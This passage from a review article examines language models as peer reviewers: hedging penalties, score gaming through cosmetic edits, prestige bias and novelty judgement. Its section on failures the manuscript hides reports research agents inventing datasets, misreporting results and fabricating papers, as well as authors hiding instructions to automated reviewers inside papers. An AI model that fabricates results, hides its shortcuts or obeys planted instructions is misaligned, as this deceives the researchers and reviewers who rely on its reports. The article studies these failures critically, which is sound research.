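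All six models tended to score the confident version higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%, with ties on the rest. The figures were 20% and 8% for GPT-5.5, and 36% and 27% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose scores vary most between runs. With a passing score of 4.5, Claude would have accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers, and only the cautious version of 2.8%. Claude's scores were also the closest to the human average in the same study, so a model can agree well with human reviewers and still have this bias.

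Native and non-native wording made little difference, and no model showed a statistically significant preference for either. To check that their method could detect such a preference, the team told three of the reviewers to put substantial weight on linguistic style, and all three then showed a strong preference for native wording. The result is good news for researchers writing in a second language, at least those whose grammar is correct.

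The written reviews also help to answer the objection about clarity. The models praised the presentation of the confident versions more, but changes in their presentation ratings were almost uncorrelated with changes in the score (a correlation of 0.04). They also wrote more favourably about the methodology, theory and contribution, none of which had changed. The models seem to have partly treated a confident tone as evidence of good science.

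The comparison probably exaggerates the effect on ordinary papers, because the cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. In a follow-up with three of the models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three models' scores, while removing words of emphasis significantly changed only Claude's. So the bias is mostly a penalty for hedging, and an author who already writes fairly directly has little to gain by sounding surer.

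Some of that penalty may be reasonable. A claim that a method "may help" is weaker than a claim that it helps, so a reader might sensibly give it less credit. The cautious rewrites also scored somewhat lower than the confident ones on an automated check of whether they still agreed with the original (0.895 versus 0.965 out of 1). Human reviewers may also react to hedging this way, but the study tested the rewrites only on models. The penalty would be especially unfortunate for unconventional work, because an author who reports a surprising result or tries a method for the first time often has good reason to hedge.

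This doesn't necessarily conflict with the laundering experiment, where papers gained both hedges and points, because laundering added far fewer hedges. It added a net 23 hedging words to a whole paper, while the cautious rewrites added about 12 to every thousand words. The laundered papers probably gained points for other reasons, such as addressing, or appearing to address, the reviewer's complaints.

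### What happens under stricter rules

Hatzel and colleagues tested whether an author can game an automated reviewer with cosmetic edits alone. They ran 984 ACL Rolling Review submissions through ten rounds of reviewing and editing. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed the papers, edited them, and checked that each edit was of a permitted type.

The team used three sets of editing rules. The first permitted only superficial changes. The second followed the instructions of Baumann and colleagues, without the parts that could lead to deeper changes. The third let the editor do anything that might help, including inventing results. As a control, the team had the model review the unedited papers repeatedly. Effect size is Cohen's *d*, the average change in score divided by the spread of the changes, and 0.2 counts as small.

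| Editing rules | Score rose | Score fell | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 22% | 0.20 |
| Adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 31% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Anything allowed | 36% | 28% | 0.10 |

The finding that 36% of papers scored higher is less impressive than it sounds, because 27% of papers in the control scored higher with no edits. Still, superficial editing produced more rises and fewer falls than chance would, and it was the only approach whose overall effect passed the team's strict test of significance. The effect was larger for papers that human reviewers had rejected, whose authors have the most reason to try it, and of these 42% rose and 19% fell.

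Allowing the model to invent results did not raise scores more than polishing did. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the invented material may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that safety training may have limited the fabrication, since the model mostly added detail about methods instead of making up evidence. This is mildly reassuring about this model, but one that fabricated more freely might have earned higher scores.

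The instructions adapted from the laundering experiment had no significant effect, which is a partial failure to replicate it. This may be because the reviewer was a smaller model, or because its scale had only nine steps, so small improvements could disappear in rounding. The team had also removed the instructions that invited substantive changes. If that explains the result, much of the original 0.45 points came from added material that resembled better science, and less from polish.

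A blind comparison by human experts could settle much of this. If the experts also preferred the laundered papers, the higher scores would look more deserved. If they saw no difference, or noticed the inventions, the scores would look like a flaw in the automated reviewer. Neither team ran this experiment, although Hatzel and colleagues call for it.

### Do models favour machine-written papers?

A rewritten paper might also score higher simply because a model wrote it. Baumann and colleagues found that the GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, and they note that this fits earlier evidence that models rate their own writing higher. But both rewriting models were GPTs, so the GPT reviewers may raise their scores more for any rewrite, whichever model wrote it. Only a test with a rewriter from another company could distinguish the two explanations.

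*LLM-REVal* (2025) makes a stronger claim of favouritism. In its simulation, model-written papers were accepted 78% of the time and human-written ones 49%. The two groups were different papers, however, so they may have differed in more than who wrote them.

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for favouritism in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used the frequency of certain words to estimate how much of each text a language model had produced, and labelled a text "AI-assisted" if the share was above 15%. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. It looks as if reviewers who used a model were especially kind to authors who had used one, and the difference between the two increases was still 0.376 points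 after the team allowed for research area.

Most of the favouritism towards AI-assisted papers disappeared when the team compared reviews of the same paper. Among the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review, it was only 0.096 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). The team then set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality, sorted the papers into four groups by that measure, and repeated the comparison. They found no significant favouritism within any group.

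Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted reviews appear to prefer AI-assisted papers because of differences in paper quality. AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, by about 0.4 to 0.5 points, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak, making up 6.2% of the lowest quality group but 2.2% of the highest.

A lenient automated reviewer can appear to favour AI-assisted papers even if it treats all papers alike. At ICLR, human reviewers gave ordinary papers an average of 5.12 and AI-assisted papers an average of 4.15. A program that gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would score ordinary papers 1.38 points higher than human reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 2.35 points higher. It would therefore appear to favour AI-assisted papers by almost a full point. GPT-4o behaved somewhat like this when the team had it write reviews from scratch, giving nearly every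 paper a score between 6 and 7. It seemed to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.625 points across a sample of all ICLR 2025 submissions, but not at all among accepted papers.

This makes a large, general preference for machine-written papers unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. The four quality groups each contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to detect a slight bias reliably. A separate analysis, which compared different papers of similar quality, found about half a point of extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers in the middle groups, where decisions are closest. The measure of quality was a single human review, and some human reviewers may mark a paper down because its prose sounds machine-written. The detection method relied on text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to papers written with newer models.

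None of this undermines the laundering experiment, which compared two versions of the same paper, so its result can't come from AI-assisted papers being weaker to begin with. A model that doesn't generally favor machine-written text may still give extra points to a paper that another model has tailored to its criticisms.

Extra points do not always lead to acceptance when people make the final decision. Sharma and colleagues found that human reviews agreed with ICLR's decisions 77.7% of the time and AI-assisted reviews 73.8%. Among papers that another human reviewer had scored 5, just below the acceptance threshold, over 90% of the AI-assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision had favoured a paper that ICLR rejected. Area chairs evidently overruled many of these generous reviews, which could not happen in an automated system that decides by score alone.

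### Failures that the manuscript hides

Laundering usually starts with real research, but a fully generated paper may describe experiments that the system didn't run.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel and colleagues, 2025) tested the version of The AI Scientist that starts from human-supplied code. Five of the system's twelve ideas failed because of coding errors. One experiment that did run was supposed to compare four values of a setting but kept it at 2 throughout, so the comparison was meaningless. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers.

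The newer, more open-ended version has similar problems. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a rival system, describes a paper that reported using two standard particle-physics simulators. The code had instead fitted a simple formula to data it had generated. A reviewer with only the manuscript would have had little chance of discovering this, however much it knew about particle physics.

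Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined such failures systematically in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They tested the newer AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory, on a puzzle they had invented so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, and the task was to learn the hidden rule that determined which rows were acceptable. The team could compare what each system did with what it reported.

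In one test, researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers at random. Without access to the altered answers, no method could reliably score above 80% or 70% respectively, so a higher score would suggest that the system had used them. Neither system did, but both sometimes used only part of the data, or made up a new dataset and tested themselves on it, and the paper didn't always disclose this. In some of these runs, the reported accuracy exceeded the limit.

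Other faults were in the choice of datasets and experiments, before the writing began. When The AI Scientist had to pick four of 20 datasets and could see the best previous result on each, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't see those results. Both systems also tended to select experiments for the final paper by their performance on the test data, which researchers are supposed to hold back for a final check. If a system tries enough variations and reports the one that did best, a lucky result looks like a discovery. Readers see only the datasets and experiment that were chosen, not the alternatives.

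Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit the work for these faults. With the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, about chance for a yes-or-no question. When it could also read the code and the logs of the system's work, accuracy rose to 74%, which is why the team wants conferences to require these records. In a 2026 version of the study, quoted by Liu and colleagues, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 81.5%. In both versions, the auditor was looking for faults the team had defined in advance. An ordinary reviewer, who doesn't know what to look for, would probably find fewer.

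Human experts also have trouble detecting failures that a paper doesn't reveal. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes another automated research system, which reported 19 discoveries. After reading the papers, at least two of three outside reviewers judged 13 of the discoveries to be sound and at least slightly new. Only six of those also satisfied an internal reviewer who inspected the code and reran experiments with more samples. Replacing the automated reviewer with a person who sees only the manuscript would therefore not solve the problem.

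Deception can exploit the same weakness. Liu and colleagues summarise a test called BadScientist, in which automated reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that AI agents had fabricated without running any experiments. Some reviewers accepted these papers even while raising concerns about integrity. Some authors have also hidden instructions to automated reviewers in their papers. Baumann and colleagues note that most conferences forbid this and punish it with rejection.

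### Why the errors run in both directions

An automated reviewer that sees only a manuscript has to rely on signs of careful work, such as ablation studies, comparisons on several datasets and firmly stated conclusions. In ordinary papers these signs often accompany good research, so a reviewer that relies on them can agree fairly well with human experts. But a language model can now produce all of them for very little money, even if nobody ran the experiments.

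A sound but unconventional paper may score lower than its content deserves. A close study of one case has no ablation study to report, a theoretical argument has no datasets, and an honest account of a surprising result may be full of hedges. A reviewer that rewards ablations, datasets and confident wording can therefore underrate such papers, as well as overrate empty papers that have these features. The evidence that reviewers overrate empty papers is fairly direct. The penalty for hedging gives some support to the idea that they underrate good unconventional ones, but none of these experiments tested unconventional papers as a group.

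Raising the passing score would not fix both errors. It would exclude some empty papers, but their authors could have them rewritten again for another 25 cents. The case study's author could add the missing signs only by inventing them or doing a different kind of research.

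## Are unorthodox but sound papers scored lower?

Unorthodox but sound papers may be scored lower, but nobody seems to have shown this directly. In the most relevant study, language models gave slightly lower scores to papers that later proved disruptive, meaning that later researchers tended to cite them instead of the work they built on. Human reviewers did the same to a lesser degree. The study did not check which papers were sound, so the lower scores may partly reflect real mistakes.

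### What a fair test would compare

Suppose an automated reviewer gave four kinds of paper these average scores out of 10. The numbers are invented.

| | Conventional | Unconventional |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Unsound | 5.0 | 4.9 |

This reviewer scores sound papers a full point lower if they are unconventional. It also distinguishes sound from unsound work less well when the work is unconventional. Sound papers score 1.5 points higher than unsound ones among conventional papers, but only 0.6 points higher among unconventional papers.

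If the reviewer took a point off every unconventional paper, sound or not, the organisers could easily correct this by adding the point back. The smaller gap between sound and unsound unconventional papers is harder to correct. Adding a point here would raise the sound ones to 6.5, but it would also raise the unsound ones to 5.9, almost a point above their conventional equivalents.

The smaller the gap between the scores of sound and unsound papers, the more often random variation reverses their order. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a standard deviation of about half a point between reviews of the same paper. With that much variation and no other differences between papers, an unsound unconventional paper would outscore a sound unconventional one about 20% of the time, compared with about 2% among conventional papers.

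Most studies can't fill in this table because they have no measure of which papers are sound. They can only compare unconventional papers as a group with conventional ones, and that comparison can suggest a bias where there is none. Suppose that 60% of conventional papers are sound but only 30% of unconventional ones are, perhaps because new methods are easier to get wrong. A fair reviewer that gave every sound paper 6.5 and every unsound paper 5.0 would average 5.9 for conventional papers and 5.45 for unconventional ones, and the 0.45-point difference would look like a penalty for being unconventional.

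A full test would also need the same four averages for human reviewers, because a model that penalises unorthodox work may still penalise it less than they do.

### Measuring how unusual a paper is

Researchers who study science in bulk can't read every paper, so they estimate how unusual a paper is from citations. The *disruption index* is based on what happened after publication. It counts the later papers that cite the original paper but none of its references (*F*), those that cite both (*B*), and those that cite its references but not the paper itself (*K*):

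*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *K*)

If 30 later papers cite only the original paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only its references, the index is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.2. If instead 10 cite only the paper and 30 cite both, the index is −0.2. The index is near 1 when the paper has largely replaced the work it built on, and near −1 when researchers cite it together with that work, as they often do when a paper refines an existing method.

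The *atypicality score*, which Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2013, needs only the paper's own references and the citation habits of the time. It takes each pair of journals that the paper cites together and calculates:

*z* = (observed − expected) / σ

"Observed" is the number of times that papers from the same period cite those two journals together. "Expected" is the average count when a computer repeatedly shuffles the citations at random, and σ is the standard deviation across those shuffles. If the expected count is 20 and σ is 10, two journals that appear together 50 times have a *z* of 3, which makes the combination familiar, while two that appear together only 5 times have a *z* of −1.5, which makes it unusual.

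A paper with many references has many values of *z*. The median measures how conventional its combinations are overall, and researchers call it the paper's "conventionality". The 10th percentile measures how unusual its strangest combinations are, and they call it the paper's "novelty". This second name is confusing because high values of *z* mean familiar combinations, so a paper with a high "novelty" value is less novel unless someone has reversed the sign.

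Neither measure depends on whether the paper is sound. A useful but conventional dataset could score as highly disruptive if everyone who uses it cites it without citing its references. A strange but correct paper that nobody cites has a disruption index of zero, the same as a paper whose citations are evenly split between the two types.

### Model scores and disruption

Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, compared human and model scores with both measures. They collected 77,845 human reviews of 28,033 papers, most of them submitted to ICLR or NeurIPS between 2017 and 2023. They matched the papers by title to SciSciNet, a database of citation measures, and spot-checked 50 of the matches.

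Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then reviewed the papers. They included versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each model received the title, keywords and full text, and a short prompt to give a score from 1 to 10 and a level of confidence. The models could not use a search engine or other tools.

All nine models inflated their scores. Their averages ranged from 7.56 to 8.98, while human scores mostly fell between 3 and 7. The abstract gives the inflation as 3 to 5 points, but the study's results show average errors of 2.1 to 3.4 points. The errors were much larger for weak papers, a pattern that inflation alone could produce. The models were off by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that human reviewers scored 3 or below, and by about a point or less on papers they scored 7 or higher.

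The models were also confident whether or not they were right. They almost always reported a confidence of at least 7 out of 10, whereas human reviewers tended to report less confidence when they gave a very low or very high score. The models were more confident with the full text than with only the abstract, even though their scores barely improved. Reliable reports of low confidence would be especially useful for unconventional papers, because the organisers could then send those papers to a human specialist.

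Akella and colleagues compared the scores with the disruption index for a smaller set of papers that had citation measures. Scores from gpt-oss-120b had a correlation of −0.21 with disruption, the strongest among the nine models, while human scores had a correlation of −0.09. Both correlations are weak, since disruption accounts for about 4% of the variation in the model's ranking of the papers and less than 1% in the human ranking.

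The reliability of the difference is hard to judge because the study does not give the number of papers behind these correlations. A later experiment on the same set used 339 papers for gpt-oss-120b and 976 for a Qwen model, so the true number may be in that range. The table shows the 95% margin of error for each number of papers, assuming the papers are a random sample and the correlation between model and human scores is 0.15, about what the study found.

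| If the number of papers was | gpt-oss-120b | Human reviewers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 339 | −0.31 to −0.11 | −0.19 to 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.26 |
| 976 | −0.27 to −0.15 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.04 to 0.20 |

The model tends to score disruptive papers lower, and this tendency is too strong to be chance with either 339 or 976 papers. The difference between the model and the human reviewers could be chance with 339 papers, but probably isn't with 976.

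The real difference may also be smaller than it looks. gpt-oss-120b had the most extreme result of nine models, and the most extreme of several noisy results is usually an overestimate. Human scores are noisy too, with fewer than three reviews per paper in the full dataset, and this noise weakens their correlation with anything else. Correcting for the amount of noise that Huang and Zhou measured at ICLR would strengthen the human correlation from −0.09 to about −0.12.

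### How the choice of papers favours the models

Akella and colleagues also report that models were slightly better than humans at predicting citations. Scores from gpt-oss-120b correlated at 0.21 with a paper's citations over five years, compared with 0.14 for human scores. The model had an AUC of 0.600 at identifying papers that ended up in the top 1% of their field by citations, compared with 0.573 for human reviewers. The other model in that test, a Qwen model, did worse than the humans, with 0.526.

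Models might help unconventional work if they could recognise important papers that human reviewers miss. However, the set of papers puts the human reviewers at a disadvantage. Akella and colleagues say it contains highly cited papers that humans had rated well, highly cited papers that humans had missed, and less cited papers that humans had rated well. It apparently leaves out less cited papers that humans had rated poorly, where the low score was a good prediction.

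These papers were old enough to have five-year citation counts, so the models may also have learned in training how some of them were received. A new submission has no reputation yet, and an unorthodox one may resemble few papers in the training data.

The effect of these problems on the disruption result is less clear. Selecting papers partly by citations could make the link between scores and disruption look stronger or weaker, depending on how disruption and citations are related in the set. Finding out which would require a sample chosen without regard to scores or citations.

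### Do models prefer familiar combinations?

The results for atypicality appear contradictory. For most models, scores correlated at about 0.04 to 0.10 with "novelty" and 0.05 to 0.15 with "conventionality", while human scores correlated at −0.10 and −0.13. If a high value means what the label suggests, the models slightly favored both novelty and conventionality, and the humans slightly disliked both.

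This is possible, because a paper can combine mostly familiar sources with one very strange pairing. A simpler explanation is that Akella and colleagues used the original *z* values, where high numbers mean familiar combinations on both measures. The models would then have slightly preferred familiar combinations, while the human reviewers slightly preferred unusual ones.

Akella and colleagues do not say whether they reversed the sign of the novelty measure. They list an unreversed median *z* among their variables, which suggests they did not. Their suggestion that models may favour work that "combines familiar elements in detectable patterns" also supports this reading. Elsewhere, though, they present the positive correlation with novelty as a sign that models notice something valuable that humans overlook. If they did not reverse the sign, the correlation is evidence that models favour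 conventional work.

If the simpler explanation of the sign is right, this is the only result in the study where models and humans lean in opposite directions, and replacing human reviewers with models would turn a small advantage for unusual combinations into a small disadvantage. But the correlations are tiny, and the measure may not suit machine learning well. Uzzi and colleagues designed it around journals, whereas machine-learning papers mostly cite a few large conferences and unpublished preprints. A paper that combines two distant ideas may therefore look conventional if both ideas appeared at NeurIPS.

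### Do human reviewers recognise disruptive papers?

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) gives a larger human baseline of 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. It first shows that the disruption index can work badly when citations are scarce. Counting only citations between ICLR papers, Huang could calculate the index for 35% of the submissions, and the values clustered near 0 and 1. If the only later paper in the count cites the original but none of its references, the index is 1, the same as for a paper that transformed its field. Only one of the eight papers that won ICLR's best paper award in 2024 and 2025 had a disruption index. SciSciNet covers far more than one conference, so the problem is probably milder in the results from Akella and colleagues.

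Huang therefore relied mainly on a newer measure, the Embedding Disruptiveness Measure. A program follows chains of citations backwards and forwards and gives each paper two vectors, one based on the work that led to it and one based on the work that followed. The paper's score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so a paper is disruptive if its two vectors point in very different directions. The measure covered 62% of the submissions and was much better than the disruption index at picking out the 2% of papers with the most citations (AUC 0.83 versus 0.60).

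By this measure, human reviewers neither rewarded nor penalised disruptive papers. Among 8,586 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and disruptiveness was −0.003, with a margin of error of about 0.02. Average disruptiveness was also nearly the same for accepted papers (0.760) and rejected papers (0.762).

This is a better result for human reviewers than the −0.09 in the smaller study, although the measures and papers differ. But it only covers papers that other researchers could find and cite. Huang reports that 71% of rejected submissions never reappeared on a preprint server or at another indexed venue. The comparison would probably miss an excellent unorthodox paper that was rejected and never appeared elsewhere. Acceptance also brings a paper readers, some of whom may build on it.

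Huang argues that reviewers undervalue certain kinds of paper, especially those that connect separate topics. Huang subtracted each paper's percentile for reviewer scores from its percentile for disruptiveness. Papers that connected topics had an average gap of 0.15, meaning they ranked about 15 percentiles higher for disruptiveness than for reviewer scores. Papers on quantum machine learning had a gap of 0.193, while those on generating video from text, a fashionable subject, had a gap of −0.265.

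These gaps show that human reviewers gave the papers no extra credit for what they later achieved, but not that reviewers marked them down. Scores were almost unrelated to disruptiveness overall, so any group of unusually disruptive papers will have a positive gap even if its scores are average. To show a penalty, Huang would need to compare the papers' scores with those of other papers of similar quality.

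Huang also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how disruptive each paper might be. The ratings were worse than chance at identifying the most cited papers, with an AUC of 0.42. But the model is old and small, it was given only titles and abstracts, and a disruptive paper need not be highly cited. Still, the result gives no reason to think that a model can identify disruptive work simply by being prompted to look for it.

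### Papers that failed after every revision

The simulation in *LLM-REVal* shows more concretely which papers an automated reviewer would not accept. The team took 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics and had a model write papers on the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then simulated the full review of each paper by writing three reviews, replying as the authors, revising the reviews and scores, and giving a final opinion as the area chair. A paper passed if its seven scores averaged at least 6. If it failed, another DeepSeek model rewrote it in response to the reviews and resubmitted it, up to five times.

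Every model-written paper had passed after two revisions, while 5% of the human-written papers (about five) had still not passed after five revisions. The low-scoring human papers disproportionately dealt with critical subjects such as bias, risk, attacks on AI systems and the limitations of existing methods. *LLM-REVal* concludes that automated reviewers systematically undervalue such research.

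The rejected papers are weak evidence for this. Human reviewers at ICLR had given them about 5 out of 10, and ICLR 2024 had accepted only one. In the simulation, the papers followed through all the revisions had an average score that started at 5.49 and then stayed between 5.53 and 5.74. DeepSeek-R1 therefore seems to have scored the papers at least as highly as human reviewers did, and it mostly rejected papers that humans had also found mediocre.

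The comparison with the model-written papers isn't fair either. To save time, the team ran no experiments for those papers and had a model predict the results. The success of those papers doesn't show that human papers with real results deserved to pass as well.

The team also counted words such as "bias", "risk", "failure" and "limitation" in each abstract. Human-written papers with more of these words tended to score lower, while model-written papers with more of them tended to score higher. The model-written abstracts stayed positive in tone no matter how many of these words they contained. The team suggests that presenting a subject negatively lowers the score, but that a critical subject does little harm if the paper presents it positively.

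This fits with the penalty for hedging that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found, and it would hurt a paper whose main result is that a popular method doesn't work. But the comparison is between different papers, and those with many negative words may have been weaker for other reasons. The team also had a model polish human-written papers, but did not rewrite the same critical paper in both a positive and a negative tone. Critical papers aren't necessarily unconventional, either. Bias and attacks on AI systems are established research subjects with standard methods, so a paper on them can be orthodox.

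### What reviews concentrate on

A reviewer can also disadvantage unorthodox work by focusing on the wrong things. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared human reviews of 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022 with reviews by GPT-5-mini. When listing strengths and weaknesses, the human reviewers emphasized novelty and clarity more, while the model emphasized empirical rigour and implementation more.

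This difference could help or harm an unconventional paper. A paper with a new question and modest experiments might do worse with GPT-5-mini, because its main strength would count for less and its main weakness for more. But an emphasis on rigour could help a careful paper on an odd question, since a reviewer focused on whether the evidence supports the conclusion has less reason to object to the question. Also, when human reviewers emphasise novelty, they may be complaining that a paper lacks it.

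Counting what reviews mention can't show whether unorthodox but sound papers are scored lower. A reviewer may discuss experiments at length and still give a high score because the idea is original. Measuring the effect would require knowing how much the score changes when a paper is more novel but equally rigorous.

*AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research* (Nesseler, 2026) describes a possible example. As a guest editor at a journal, Nesseler received a paper with solid data analysis but an uncertain theoretical basis, and chose two reviewers for their knowledge of the theory. Both recommended rejection, but their reports were mainly about statistical methods and asked for more discussion of ethics, which the paper already covered. The reports also had very similar structures. Nesseler suspected that a language model had written much of both, and stepped down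 as editor rather than reject the paper on that basis.

Nesseler fears that reviews like these will push researchers towards the same structure, theory and statistical methods. His account shows how a generic review can miss the question that matters most for a particular paper. But neither reviewer had said they used AI, and Nesseler had no proof that they did. Human reviewers asked for generic additional tests long before language models existed. Nesseler also had doubts about the paper's theory, so the paper may not have been sound.

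### Does the author's institution affect the score?

Researchers outside the leading universities may be more likely to write unorthodox papers, because they have less contact with the people who set a field's conventions. If automated reviewers give lower scores to authors from less prestigious institutions, some unconventional work could suffer whatever its content. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias by attaching different invented authors to the same papers.

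The experiment used ten articles from *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*), a leading general science journal. For each article, it combined 40 names with four real universities: two famous ones (Harvard and Stanford) and two less prestigious public ones in the same states (Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus). GPT-4o-mini then acted as an editor and as a specialist reviewer. Repeated runs produced 402,500 responses.

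The less prestigious universities lowered the editor's quality scores by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by about 0.6%. They also raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, although this difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The effect on the editor's scores was largest in the social sciences (1.7%) and smallest in the physical sciences (0.5%).

Gender made little difference overall, but its effect depended on the university's prestige. Women did worse relative to men at less prestigious universities than they did at famous ones, and the gap differed by 0.6% in the reviewer's scores and 1.6 percentage points in recommendations to reject. This difference remained statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

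These effects are small, especially next to the inflation of several points that Akella and colleagues found. The huge number of responses gives a precise estimate for these ten papers and four universities, but the results for other papers and universities could be quite different. On the other hand, *PNAS* had already published all ten papers, so most were far from being rejected. Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect for borderline submissions, where a small change in the score can change the decision.

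Other audits found similar results. Howell and colleagues describe one of more than 1,000 economics papers, in which language models gave higher ratings to papers attributed to elite institutions and prominent male authors. In another, nine models reviewing machine-learning papers consistently favoured highly ranked institutions. Human reviewers also favour prestigious institutions, but without human reviews of the same papers, these audits can't show whether the models do so more or less than humans.

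Hiding the authors' names removes most of the problem, and large machine-learning conferences already do this. But it may not be enough when an author's work is already known. Before the experiment, GPT-4o-mini correctly named who had written six of the ten *PNAS* papers, even though the published versions appeared after its training data ended. That data had apparently included earlier drafts and news coverage. The team had to alter the titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognising the papers. Any advantage from being recognised would go to established authors.

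None of these audits measured how unconventional the papers were. Howell and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that human reviewers' bias is stronger for interdisciplinary and less traditional manuscripts. If models share this pattern, an unorthodox paper from an obscure university could be marked down by more than the two effects added together, but nobody appears to have tested the combination.

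### The missing comparison

Claims that automated reviewers penalise unconventional work are more common than tests of them. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, argue that machine assessment may favour research that follows standard patterns and penalise ideas that could change a field. They did not test this, but trained software to distinguish human reviews from AI-generated ones, which it did with 99.61% accuracy. The best clues to an AI-generated review were repetition and a lack of personal touches, but a formulaic review can still give an unconventional paper a fair score.

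No known study varies how unconventional a paper is while keeping its soundness the same. The existing evidence also comes mostly from older or smaller models. Newer ones may behave differently, since some, such as GPT-5.4, no longer inflate their scores. A stricter model might treat unconventional papers more fairly, or it might keep the same preferences and give lower scores overall.

It is difficult to compare scores for unorthodox and conventional papers of equal soundness because a paper's question and method are part of its content. Researchers can change the author's name or replace "may help" with "helps" without changing the science, which is why prestige and hedging have been tested so thoroughly. Replacing a standard method with a strange one produces a different paper and might introduce a real mistake, in which case a reviewer would be right to lower the score. Someone would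 have to check the soundness of both versions without relying on the reviewers being tested, and there may be no agreed way to check a method that few people have used.

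## Are unusual research ideas and grant proposals scored lower before there are results?

Human evaluators gave highly novel proposals lower scores in at least one randomised experiment. The evidence about language models is thinner. In the most direct test, a small study of Austrian grant proposals, GPT-4o seemed to ignore novelty rather than penalise it. Larger studies show that models are poor at recognising novelty, which is different from penalising it.

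Before there are results, a reviewer can check only whether the planned study's design could answer its question, so the rest of the score is a forecast. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* that scoring a proposal partly means estimating how likely it is to succeed and how valuable success would be.

An unusual idea is often less likely to be true than a familiar one but more valuable if it is. Suppose a familiar hypothesis has a 60% chance of being true and a surprising one has a 10% chance, but confirming the surprising one would be worth ten times as much. The surprising one has the higher expected value (0.1 × 10 = 1, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6), yet a reviewer who scores by plausibility will rank it second. The eventual outcome doesn't settle whether the reviewer was right, because a good idea can still fail. Thelwall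 and colleagues give the example of a reasonable idea for a vaccine that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects.

### Ideas judged by the scientists who know the problem best

The largest set of expert ratings comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, the background to it and the authors' hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed new hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

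The team sent authors five of these ideas based on their own paper. The authors rated each idea on its novelty, feasibility, and probability of being true, and on their willingness to adopt it. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Three automated judges then rated the ideas using the same instructions and scale: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Deep Research, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web. Deep Research did best, but no judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. Giving the judges the scientist's own ideas, so that they could imitate that person's outlook, usually helped a little, but it made Deep Research worse at judging novelty when that outlook conflicted with the search results about what was new.

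A correlation of 0.35 with individual scientists' ratings is low, but individual human reviewers at machine-learning and language-technology conferences have correlations of only about 0.18 to 0.26 with each other. The scientists also rated ideas that resembled their own hypotheses as more feasible, more likely to be true and less novel, and they were more willing to adopt them even after Bao and colleagues allowed for those ratings. A neutral judge would have agreed with the scientists somewhat less because it did not share that preference.

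The narrow range of the judges' scores is harder to excuse. All three judges put most ideas in the upper middle of the nine-point scale and rarely used the extremes, which the scientists used routinely. Explicitly encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. A bold idea might deserve an 8 for novelty and a 2 for probability, but if a judge gives it a 6 for both, readers can't tell from the scores what made it unusual.

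Bao and colleagues also tested whether the judges could identify which of two ideas a scientist had rated as more novel. In one test, they compared the scores each judge had given the two ideas separately. In the other, they asked each judge directly which idea was more novel.

| Judge | Correct on novelty, from separate scores | Correct on novelty, asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% |
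| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |

When the models scored each idea separately, their accuracy on novelty fell below the 50% expected from guessing, more likely because of ties than because they tended to rate the more novel idea lower. A judge that gave both ideas the same score in 40% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would pick the right winner only 30% of the time. The models were also right less than 50% of the time on feasibility, which an aversion to novelty would not explain.

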